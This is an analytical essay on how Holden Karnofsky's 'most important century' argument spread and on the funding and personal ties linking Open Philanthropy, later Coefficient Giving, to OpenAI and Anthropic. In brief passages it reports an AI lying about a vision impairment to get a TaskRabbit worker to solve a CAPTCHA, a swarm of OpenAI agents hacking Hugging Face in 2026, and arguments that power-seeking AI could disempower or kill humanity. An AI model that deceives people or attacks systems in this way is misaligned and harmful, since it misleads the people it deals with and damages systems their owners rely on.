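Barnett left out digital people, MacAskill's objection and the list of helpful actions. He replaced PASTA with artificial general intelligence, which lost Karnofsky's point that AI might transform the world just by automating research. He also left out caution and competition, and gave misalignment only two short paragraphs near the end. So viewers mainly heard that AI could be enormously powerful and might come soon. Karnofsky had reviewed the script, but six months later he advised people not to spread that message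 by itself.

Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the channel. In July 2021 abergal and ClaireZabel (2021), in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, invited applications from people who wanted to bring more talented people into work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy gave Rational Animations $285,000 in its first two grants, and Open Philanthropy dates its earliest support to November 2021, eight months before the film. It later gave another $1 million, followed by €2.74 million, or about $3 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs*. (Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists exactly half as much for the last grant.)

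Open Philanthropy funded the channel and two of its staff were involved in the script, so the film is poor evidence that outsiders found the series convincing. The grants were for videos on AI risk and several other subjects, so they don't show that Open Philanthropy commissioned this film.

### The same phrase with a different argument

In April 2023, TED-Ed, which makes animated lessons for students, released *The most important century in human history*. A transcript, Sozai's *Is AI the most important technology of the century?*, never mentions Karnofsky and contains nothing about explosive growth, digital people or biological anchors, though the video's title makes it sound like another retelling.

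The narrator compares this century with the ages of Alexander the Great, the rise of Islam and the Industrial Revolution, then gives rough odds of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. The odds are around 0.1% for nuclear winter and climate change, and 3% for pandemics. These figures closely match Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

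In the last part, on AI, the narrator explains that even a machine that respected human life might do lasting harm if its makers had kept it safe by making its beliefs too rigid. It could then lock humanity into one set of values, even though later generations have usually judged earlier ones to be morally mistaken. This resembles the lock-in Karnofsky describes, but here the danger comes from an AI with good intentions.

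TED-Ed made the video with the Forethought Foundation, a research group that MacAskill led, and the argument is much closer to his work and Ord's than to Karnofsky's. The phrase may have come from the series, but MacAskill had been writing about "the most influential time in history" since 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Forethought Foundation Global Priorities Research* records a grant of about $349,000 to the foundation, but the money was for academic research and nothing connects it to the video.

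Other educational channels were connected to Open Philanthropy only through funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt*, it agreed to pay the design studio Kurzgesagt about $2.65 million over two years for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future. The contract shows which subjects Open Philanthropy wanted to bring to a large audience, but not whether the studio adopted any of Karnofsky's arguments.

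### How 80,000 Hours made its own case

80,000 Hours has called AI risk the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so Karnofsky's 2021 series can't have led to that decision. The influence is easier to see in the charity's later arguments for it, which drew more on Carlsmith than on Karnofsky.

Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* introduced the subject to 80,000 Hours' readers in 2022. It focused on power-seeking by AI systems with the three features Carlsmith had listed the year before.

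Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) replaced Hilton's article with one that relies much more on experiments and incidents. Qureshi (2025) explains in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* that they meant it as a detailed introduction to how AI could disempower humanity. The article opens with an AI that hired a person through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the AI claimed to have a vision impairment.

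Fenwick and Qureshi started with a lie to one worker, which is more modest than the settlement of the galaxy and much easier to believe. Their argument about numbers was still very like Karnofsky's. They imagined hundreds of millions of copies of a roughly human-level AI, equal to a significant fraction of the world's working-age population. That number is close to his, so this part probably came from him.

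In February 2026, 80,000 Hours published *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), which mentions the arguments that AI will be a "second species" and that it will make this "the most important century", then offers one the charity finds more compelling. It argues that if AI can replace human workers in the most valuable fields, it could produce new ideas and wealth so quickly that people would face many new dangers at once.

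Much of this also appears in Karnofsky's account of growth, including the feedback loop between people and ideas. But economists had described that loop long before him, so Qureshi didn't necessarily take it from the series. She also argued that AI could transform society without explosive growth, and that some of the dangers would remain even if AI never automated much work.

This version is easier to defend because it doesn't require comparing this century with every other one. Readers can accept it even if they think lock-in is far-fetched or expect the next century to matter more.

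In a 2023 interview with Karnofsky, the 80,000 Hours host disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the charity's biggest supporter, so 80,000 Hours is not an independent judge of these arguments. It may well have reached its conclusions sincerely, but its agreement with its funder is weaker evidence than agreement from someone with no such ties.

### Interviews, courses and a borrowed term

Karnofsky said in a 2021 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, that Open Philanthropy's technical reports were hard for an interested layperson to follow. He was frustrated that nobody had combined them into a single argument he could point people to. Podcasts made the argument even easier to follow, though listeners couldn't check the sources while listening.

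The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Holden Karnofsky in October 2021, about three weeks after the main series ended. In *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky says he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell because they wanted something like Wirecutter, a product-review site, for charities. Listeners therefore heard about his search for reliable charities before they heard his claims about AI. That may well have made him more persuasive, but finding good charities is not much evidence of skill at predicting technology.

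Dwarkesh Patel, whose Dwarkesh Podcast has many listeners in the technology industry, interviewed Karnofsky in January 2023 for the episode *Holden Karnofsky*. Later that year, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*, Karnofsky spent about seven minutes on what people with an audience could do differently. These interviews show that hosts found him interesting, but not that they or their listeners accepted the thesis.

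Courses tended to use single pieces instead of the whole argument. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course for newcomers to the field, assigned Cotra's essay about the eight-year-old who inherits a company. Students can learn from it why alignment might be hard without accepting any claims about this century.

The term "transformative AI" spread further than the arguments around it, and economists can find it convenient without sharing Karnofsky's fears. "Economic Growth under Transformative AI", Trammell and Korinek's review of theories of automation and growth, keeps his idea of defining AI by its effects. But the review is about output and wages, so accidents and misuse matter little to its analysis.

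In a footnote to his Cold Takes post on caution and competition, Karnofsky also recommended other people's explanations of misaligned AI. He called a Vox article by Kelsey Piper the shortest and most accessible one he knew, and also listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*. All three came out before the series, so a later writer who made similar points about misalignment could easily have learned them from these works.

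### A more direct warning

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a machine far more intelligent than people, built with anything like existing methods, would kill everyone. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the date, so they don't need a forecast like biological anchors. They also don't need to claim that this century matters more than all others.

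Karnofsky asked readers to stay alert and take a few safe steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of such machines everywhere. They can demand this because they consider disaster nearly certain. Someone who gives it a 10% chance has to weigh it against the medicines and wealth that AI might bring.

Their message avoids the problem in Karnofsky's story about the friend. The word "anyone" in the title means that not even the right country or company could build the machine safely, so a reader who believes this has no reason to race. But that is a very strong claim, and a reader who accepts only that the machine would be immensely powerful might still want to build it first.

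### What readers and viewers made of it

A video directory listed about 335,000 views for TED-Ed's video and 7,600 for the Dwarkesh Podcast interview on YouTube. These figures are limited evidence, since the directory doesn't say when it counted them and the interview also had podcast listeners. Still, far more people appear to have watched TED-Ed's video, which had dropped most of Karnofsky's argument, than watched him explain it in the interview.

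The influence of the series on the general public is unproven. View counts can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and public interest in AI rose sharply after ChatGPT, so it would be very hard to tell how much of any later concern came from the series. The series clearly influenced people who already followed these debates, but the best evidence of how they reacted is a few comments.

Without the Rational Animations film, one viewer would have read the series months later or not at all. They had put it off because they expected it to be unconvincing. They found the film unconvincing too, because it didn't explain how governments would react or why existing methods should lead to general intelligence. They also asked whether it would make any difference if this century were only the 17th most important.

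The same viewer already expected transformative AI this century and was looking for work on AI safety. They criticised such arguments partly to separate the real reasons for this view from their own deference to respected people in the movement. One comment can't show how common this deference was, but Garfinkel had noticed something similar.

AI researchers were a harder audience. In a pilot survey reported in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Vael Gates and a colleague showed eight introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, picked at random from people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, and Cotra's essay second to last. The favourite was a set of posts by Steinhardt, who had advised Open Philanthropy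 on its 2015 report.

Many respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see evidence from experiments instead of philosophy and fear. Cotra's and Carlsmith's pieces were popular among effective altruists, so writers in that community could easily have misjudged what would persuade a researcher.

But people may like a text because its claims are so modest. Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned existential risk, and commenters pointed out that researchers might have preferred the least alarming conclusion. The survey didn't ask whether anything had changed the researchers' minds. It also included a talk by Gates, which ranked near the top, but not Karnofsky's series.

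## Grants, personal ties and a new name, 2017 to 2026

Several people who retold Open Philanthropy's arguments had received money from it. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies building the technology it warned about. The first large tie dates from March 2017, ten months after Karnofsky's two posts on AI.

### $30 million and a seat on the board

That month Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, four times what it had given to all work on AI risk by September 2016. On the grant's web page, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

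OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Open Philanthropy believed that the few organisations building the most advanced AI would be essential to making it safe, because they could give safety researchers a good place to work and make the subject respectable. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing the risks.

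The page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy disclosed more than most funders would. It wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, so some of the advice that OpenAI was important very likely came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI also reviewed the page before it was published. The advice turned out to be right, since OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies. But in 2017 a reader couldn't tell whether advisers without a stake would have agreed.

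Open Philanthropy planned to assess later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky discussed the grant in the January 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

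He didn't name any decision that went differently because he was on the board, so his answer doesn't show that the partnership worked. By then his wife was running one of OpenAI's rivals, which might have made him harsher about OpenAI, but he was also defending his own grant. Moskovitz, who funded the grant, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

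### Karnofsky's path to Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky was now married to the president of an AI company while he ran the largest funder of work on AI risk. He left that job in stages:

- **8 March 2023:** he began a leave of absence to work directly on AI safety, as he had announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*.
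- **July 2023:** he stopped running the organisation with Alexander Berger, who became its sole chief executive. Karnofsky stayed on as Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy.
- **29 April 2024:** he left to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, according to Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*.
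- **January 2025:** he joined Anthropic. The company didn't announce it, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2025) the next month.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky wrote that he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. He also thought the organization would benefit if his role in its funding decisions were less ambiguous, especially given his marriage. A commenter, Adam Scholl, replied that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming in someone trying to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if governments paused AI. Karnofsky answered that his wife wasn't currently planning to sell all her shares.

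Scholl's ranking was a guess, but a pause would clearly have been expensive for Karnofsky's household. Since 2023 Karnofsky has worked mainly on safety standards that companies adopt voluntarily at first and governments might enforce later, a milder remedy than a pause. According to Harvard's profile of him, he wrote at Carnegie about the principles behind commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of more powerful models. Anthropic then hired him to work on that policy.

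He had an honest reason to choose this approach, since some AI companies were interested in such standards. But it is also the approach that someone with a stake in Anthropic would find most comfortable. In 2021 he warned readers that people may overrate the "competition" view partly because speeding up an AI company can make them rich, a warning that now applies to him.

Three of his former colleagues, Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, left the funder in 2025, as Berger noted in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Carlsmith went to Anthropic. Cotra, on whose forecasts much of the 2021 series relied, is married to Christiano, one of the two advisers named on the OpenAI grant page. Berger also wrote that he competes for staff with AI companies, where people working on safety can earn millions of dollars a year. Employees who might want such a job later have some reason to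 soften their criticism of those companies.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

In a published summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many of its staff had close ties to the groups it funded, and that these ties gave them useful information as well as conflicts.

Staff who investigate grants must list their relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors wherever these overlap with their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides how to handle each serious conflict. Sometimes the investigator only has to tell whoever approves the grant. In other cases, someone independent reviews the grant, or the investigator withdraws completely. The policy also bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

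These rules are sensible for a single grant, but they help much less when most of the experts a funder trusts belong to one social circle, because recusing one person doesn't remove an outlook the others share. Most disclosures under the rules also go to colleagues rather than the public. The funder has changed its policy on publishing relationships since 2017, so if it made a grant like the OpenAI one today, readers might never learn about personal ties such as an engagement.

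The funder still discloses some personal ties. In his 2025 letter, Berger used MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, as an example of an early bet that paid off, and mentioned in a footnote that his wife had joined its staff in December. The funder first gave MATS $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now trains around 100 people at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The growth figures are impressive, but they come from a grantee and measure how many people joined the field, not whether their work has made AI safer.

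### Influence on policy

In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to campaign for AI regulation, but by 2023 its critics were mostly complaining about its influence in Washington. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that the resulting rules would favour the leading AI companies.

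Paying a fellow's salary affects whose advice lawmakers hear, though it doesn't give the donor control over that advice. Open Philanthropy has also supported advocacy more directly, recommending $3 million over two years for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, some of the grants the funder recommends now come from an "action fund", which American law allows to lobby much more freely than an ordinary charity.

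The attacks later came from inside the government. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups in the process. As a venture capitalist, Sacks had a financial interest in start-ups doing well. His accusation was about Anthropic, but people who make it often include the funder, because of its donors' investment in the company and Karnofsky's marriage.

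Berger defended the funder's role in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He argued that governments move too slowly to create safeguards for AI and that people may not want companies to regulate themselves. He also thought philanthropy was the right source of support for causes that have a strong ethical argument but might not win a majority of votes.

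The second argument works well for bed nets and farm animals but is less convincing for AI policy, because a law on AI binds everyone, including the majority who never chose the donor. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes an event where Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed what the new AI money means for democracy.

### Two new names

On 15 October 2025 the funder renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that because most of its AI grants were meant to reduce risks, some people had concluded that it opposed AI, or even technological progress in general. Karnofsky had worried about the same complaint in 2016.

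The funder replied that it was strongly in favour of technology and thought AI might become the most important technology ever developed. It still expected most of its best opportunities to involve preventing catastrophes. Markets neglect that work because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay for it, and companies in a race tend to spend too little on safety. But the funder was also becoming interested in projects that would help people benefit as much as possible from AI.

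The correction was fair, since Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he expected AI to do far more good than harm. But the funder said it wasn't leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it chose grants, so the new name mainly changed the presentation. The funder removed the word "risks" in the same month Sacks made his accusation. Nothing shows that one caused the other, and the funder had tried to correct the same impression in two earlier posts.

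A month later, on 18 November, the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. In algebra, a coefficient multiplies what follows it, and the funder hoped to multiply other people's donations. Its programmes became funds that other donors could pay into, and it invited anyone who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Donors other than Good Ventures provided over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025.

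More donors would make the funder less dependent on one couple's opinions and investments, but this had probably not happened yet for its AI work. When the funder changed its name, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice, mostly to global health.

### Project Tailwind

The funder's tone has changed more than its grantmaking rules. For years, Open Philanthropy said on its AI programme page that machines might outperform humans at most intellectual work in the coming decades, but that it was "difficult or impossible to make confident forecasts in this area". In 2016 Karnofsky hedged nearly every claim and feared that publicity would do harm.

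In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public appeal for people to start new AI safety organisations. Its home page opens with the words "The world is not ready for transformative AI." There the funder tells readers that they could solve one of the critical problems nobody has taken responsibility for.

The opening line is very close to one of the six messages Karnofsky recommended in 2023, when he wanted audiences to be careful rather than excited. Project Tailwind instead uses it as a slogan to recruit ambitious founders. Such an appeal has to sound urgent to work, and the slogan gives no probability or date that anyone could later check.

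Still, the evidence justifies much of the change. Berger spent most of his career at the funder on global health, and he admitted in his 2025 letter that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He half expected progress to slow down each year, but it didn't. He concluded that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He now has an interest in praising his organisation's early bets, but his account is more persuasive because he admits he was wrong.

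### How much it gives

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, more than in any earlier year. By September 2026, according to Smith, it had given away $7 billion in total and was on course to give $2 billion that year.

The funder's spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure is more than 100 times what MIRI raised in 2014. Berger warned that total AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because the funder's staff wanted to spend time helping create organisations that could grow later.

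The funder's largest single grant went to malaria. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, of which it provided $212 million and GiveWell the rest. It also committed $1 billion to GiveWell, and *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* describes this commitment as a one-off surge. So it would be wrong to treat the funder as a front for the AI industry or for people who fear AI.

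$157 million a year has a very large effect on a small field. Researchers who think the danger from AI is serious can get funding to study it, while those who think it is exaggerated have no comparable funder. This could make expert opinion in the field look more united than it otherwise would, even if the funder never asked anyone to change a conclusion.

### Shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. According to the New York Times article that Jacobine quotes, he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them. The shares would be worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

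The transfer removes the simplest motive, personal gain, but whatever charitable work the shares eventually pay for still has an interest in their value. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, claimed that the nonprofit holding the shares is Good Ventures, that they make up most of its portfolio, and that their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that the groups Good Ventures supports can't let Anthropic fail. One of his examples was METR, which tests Anthropic's models and which he described as being on the company's payroll.

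Outsiders cannot confirm those figures while the couple keep the nonprofit's name private. "Payroll" is an exaggeration, since even in Bass's account the money reaches METR only through several other organisations. He also assumed that researchers would protect the share price rather than report what they found. But if Good Ventures does hold the shares, Anthropic's success increases the budget for people who are supposed to judge Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, and keeping the nonprofit's name secret makes it worse.

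To limit such conflicts, the funder decided in October 2026 that it will normally give any shares it receives for investing in AI or biosecurity companies straight to the Against Malaria Foundation. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in these companies. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep the funder's work on AI policy "credibly independent".

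This is a good rule, but it covers only shares the funder receives in future, so it doesn't settle what happens to the couple's old stake in Anthropic. The independence also isn't quite complete, because Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and if the foundation becomes rich from AI shares, the funder can spend more of its own money on other things.

### After the flotation

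Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of theirs. At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported by KQED, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion, about fifteen times the total Moskovitz and Tuna have given through Good Ventures.

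Before the sale, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion for philanthropy. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, it would come to $37 billion annually. Berger rounded this to about $40 billion, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than 10% of all American giving.

Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expected it and OpenAI's own foundation to be the two main channels for this money. Berger said his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff would give through it. If they give a lot, Coefficient Giving will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna but more on people who made their fortunes at a company it may need to criticise.

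Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out the related problem that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their share prices. Her example was Redwood Research, which received $36 million from the funder in November 2025. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Berger said Redwood wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and he is probably right. But a crash in AI shares could leave groups like it short of money.

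In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely such a crash was. One commenter reported an estimate from the AI model Claude of a 10% chance of an 80% fall within two years, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is only partly reassuring, since share prices can collapse while the technology keeps improving, as happened with internet companies after 2000.

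### Informed access or bias

One reasonable view is that these ties helped Open Philanthropy. Friends at the leading laboratories told it that a few general methods might achieve a great deal, years before most institutions noticed, and its relationships at OpenAI allowed it to place someone on the board. On this view, a funder that kept its distance would have learned less. Another reasonable view is that Open Philanthropy heard mostly from people who already believed in powerful AI, and then funded more of them.

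Both are probably true, and a conflict of interest can push in more than one direction:

| Tie | Which way it would push |
|---|---|
| Advisers who worked at OpenAI | Towards thinking that powerful AI was near and that OpenAI mattered |
| Karnofsky's marriage and his job at Anthropic | Towards voluntary standards and trust in careful companies, and against a pause |
| The donors' shares in Anthropic | Towards wanting Anthropic to succeed, and against a pause |
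| Future donations from Anthropic's staff | Towards criticising the company less |
| Grantees' dependence on the funder | Towards treating the danger as serious, since their funding depends on it |

Critics such as Bass think money explains the alarm about AI. The financial tie that most clearly encourages alarm is the grantees' need for funding, which would exist even if nobody involved owned AI shares. Shares in Anthropic give their owners a reason to believe that AI will be powerful and profitable, but much less reason to believe that it might kill everyone.

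Open Philanthropy published its main arguments in 2015 and 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so shares in the company can't have influenced them. Friendships could have influenced them, because Karnofsky was already close to his advisers. Influence is a greater concern for the 2021 series, because his wife had co-founded Anthropic by then.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Moskovitz told The New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His claim deserves more trust because it went against his interests. If the companies slowed down, the shares he had given away would probably be worth less and pay for less good. Other former allies have been harsher. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, so these ties have not kept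 everyone loyal.
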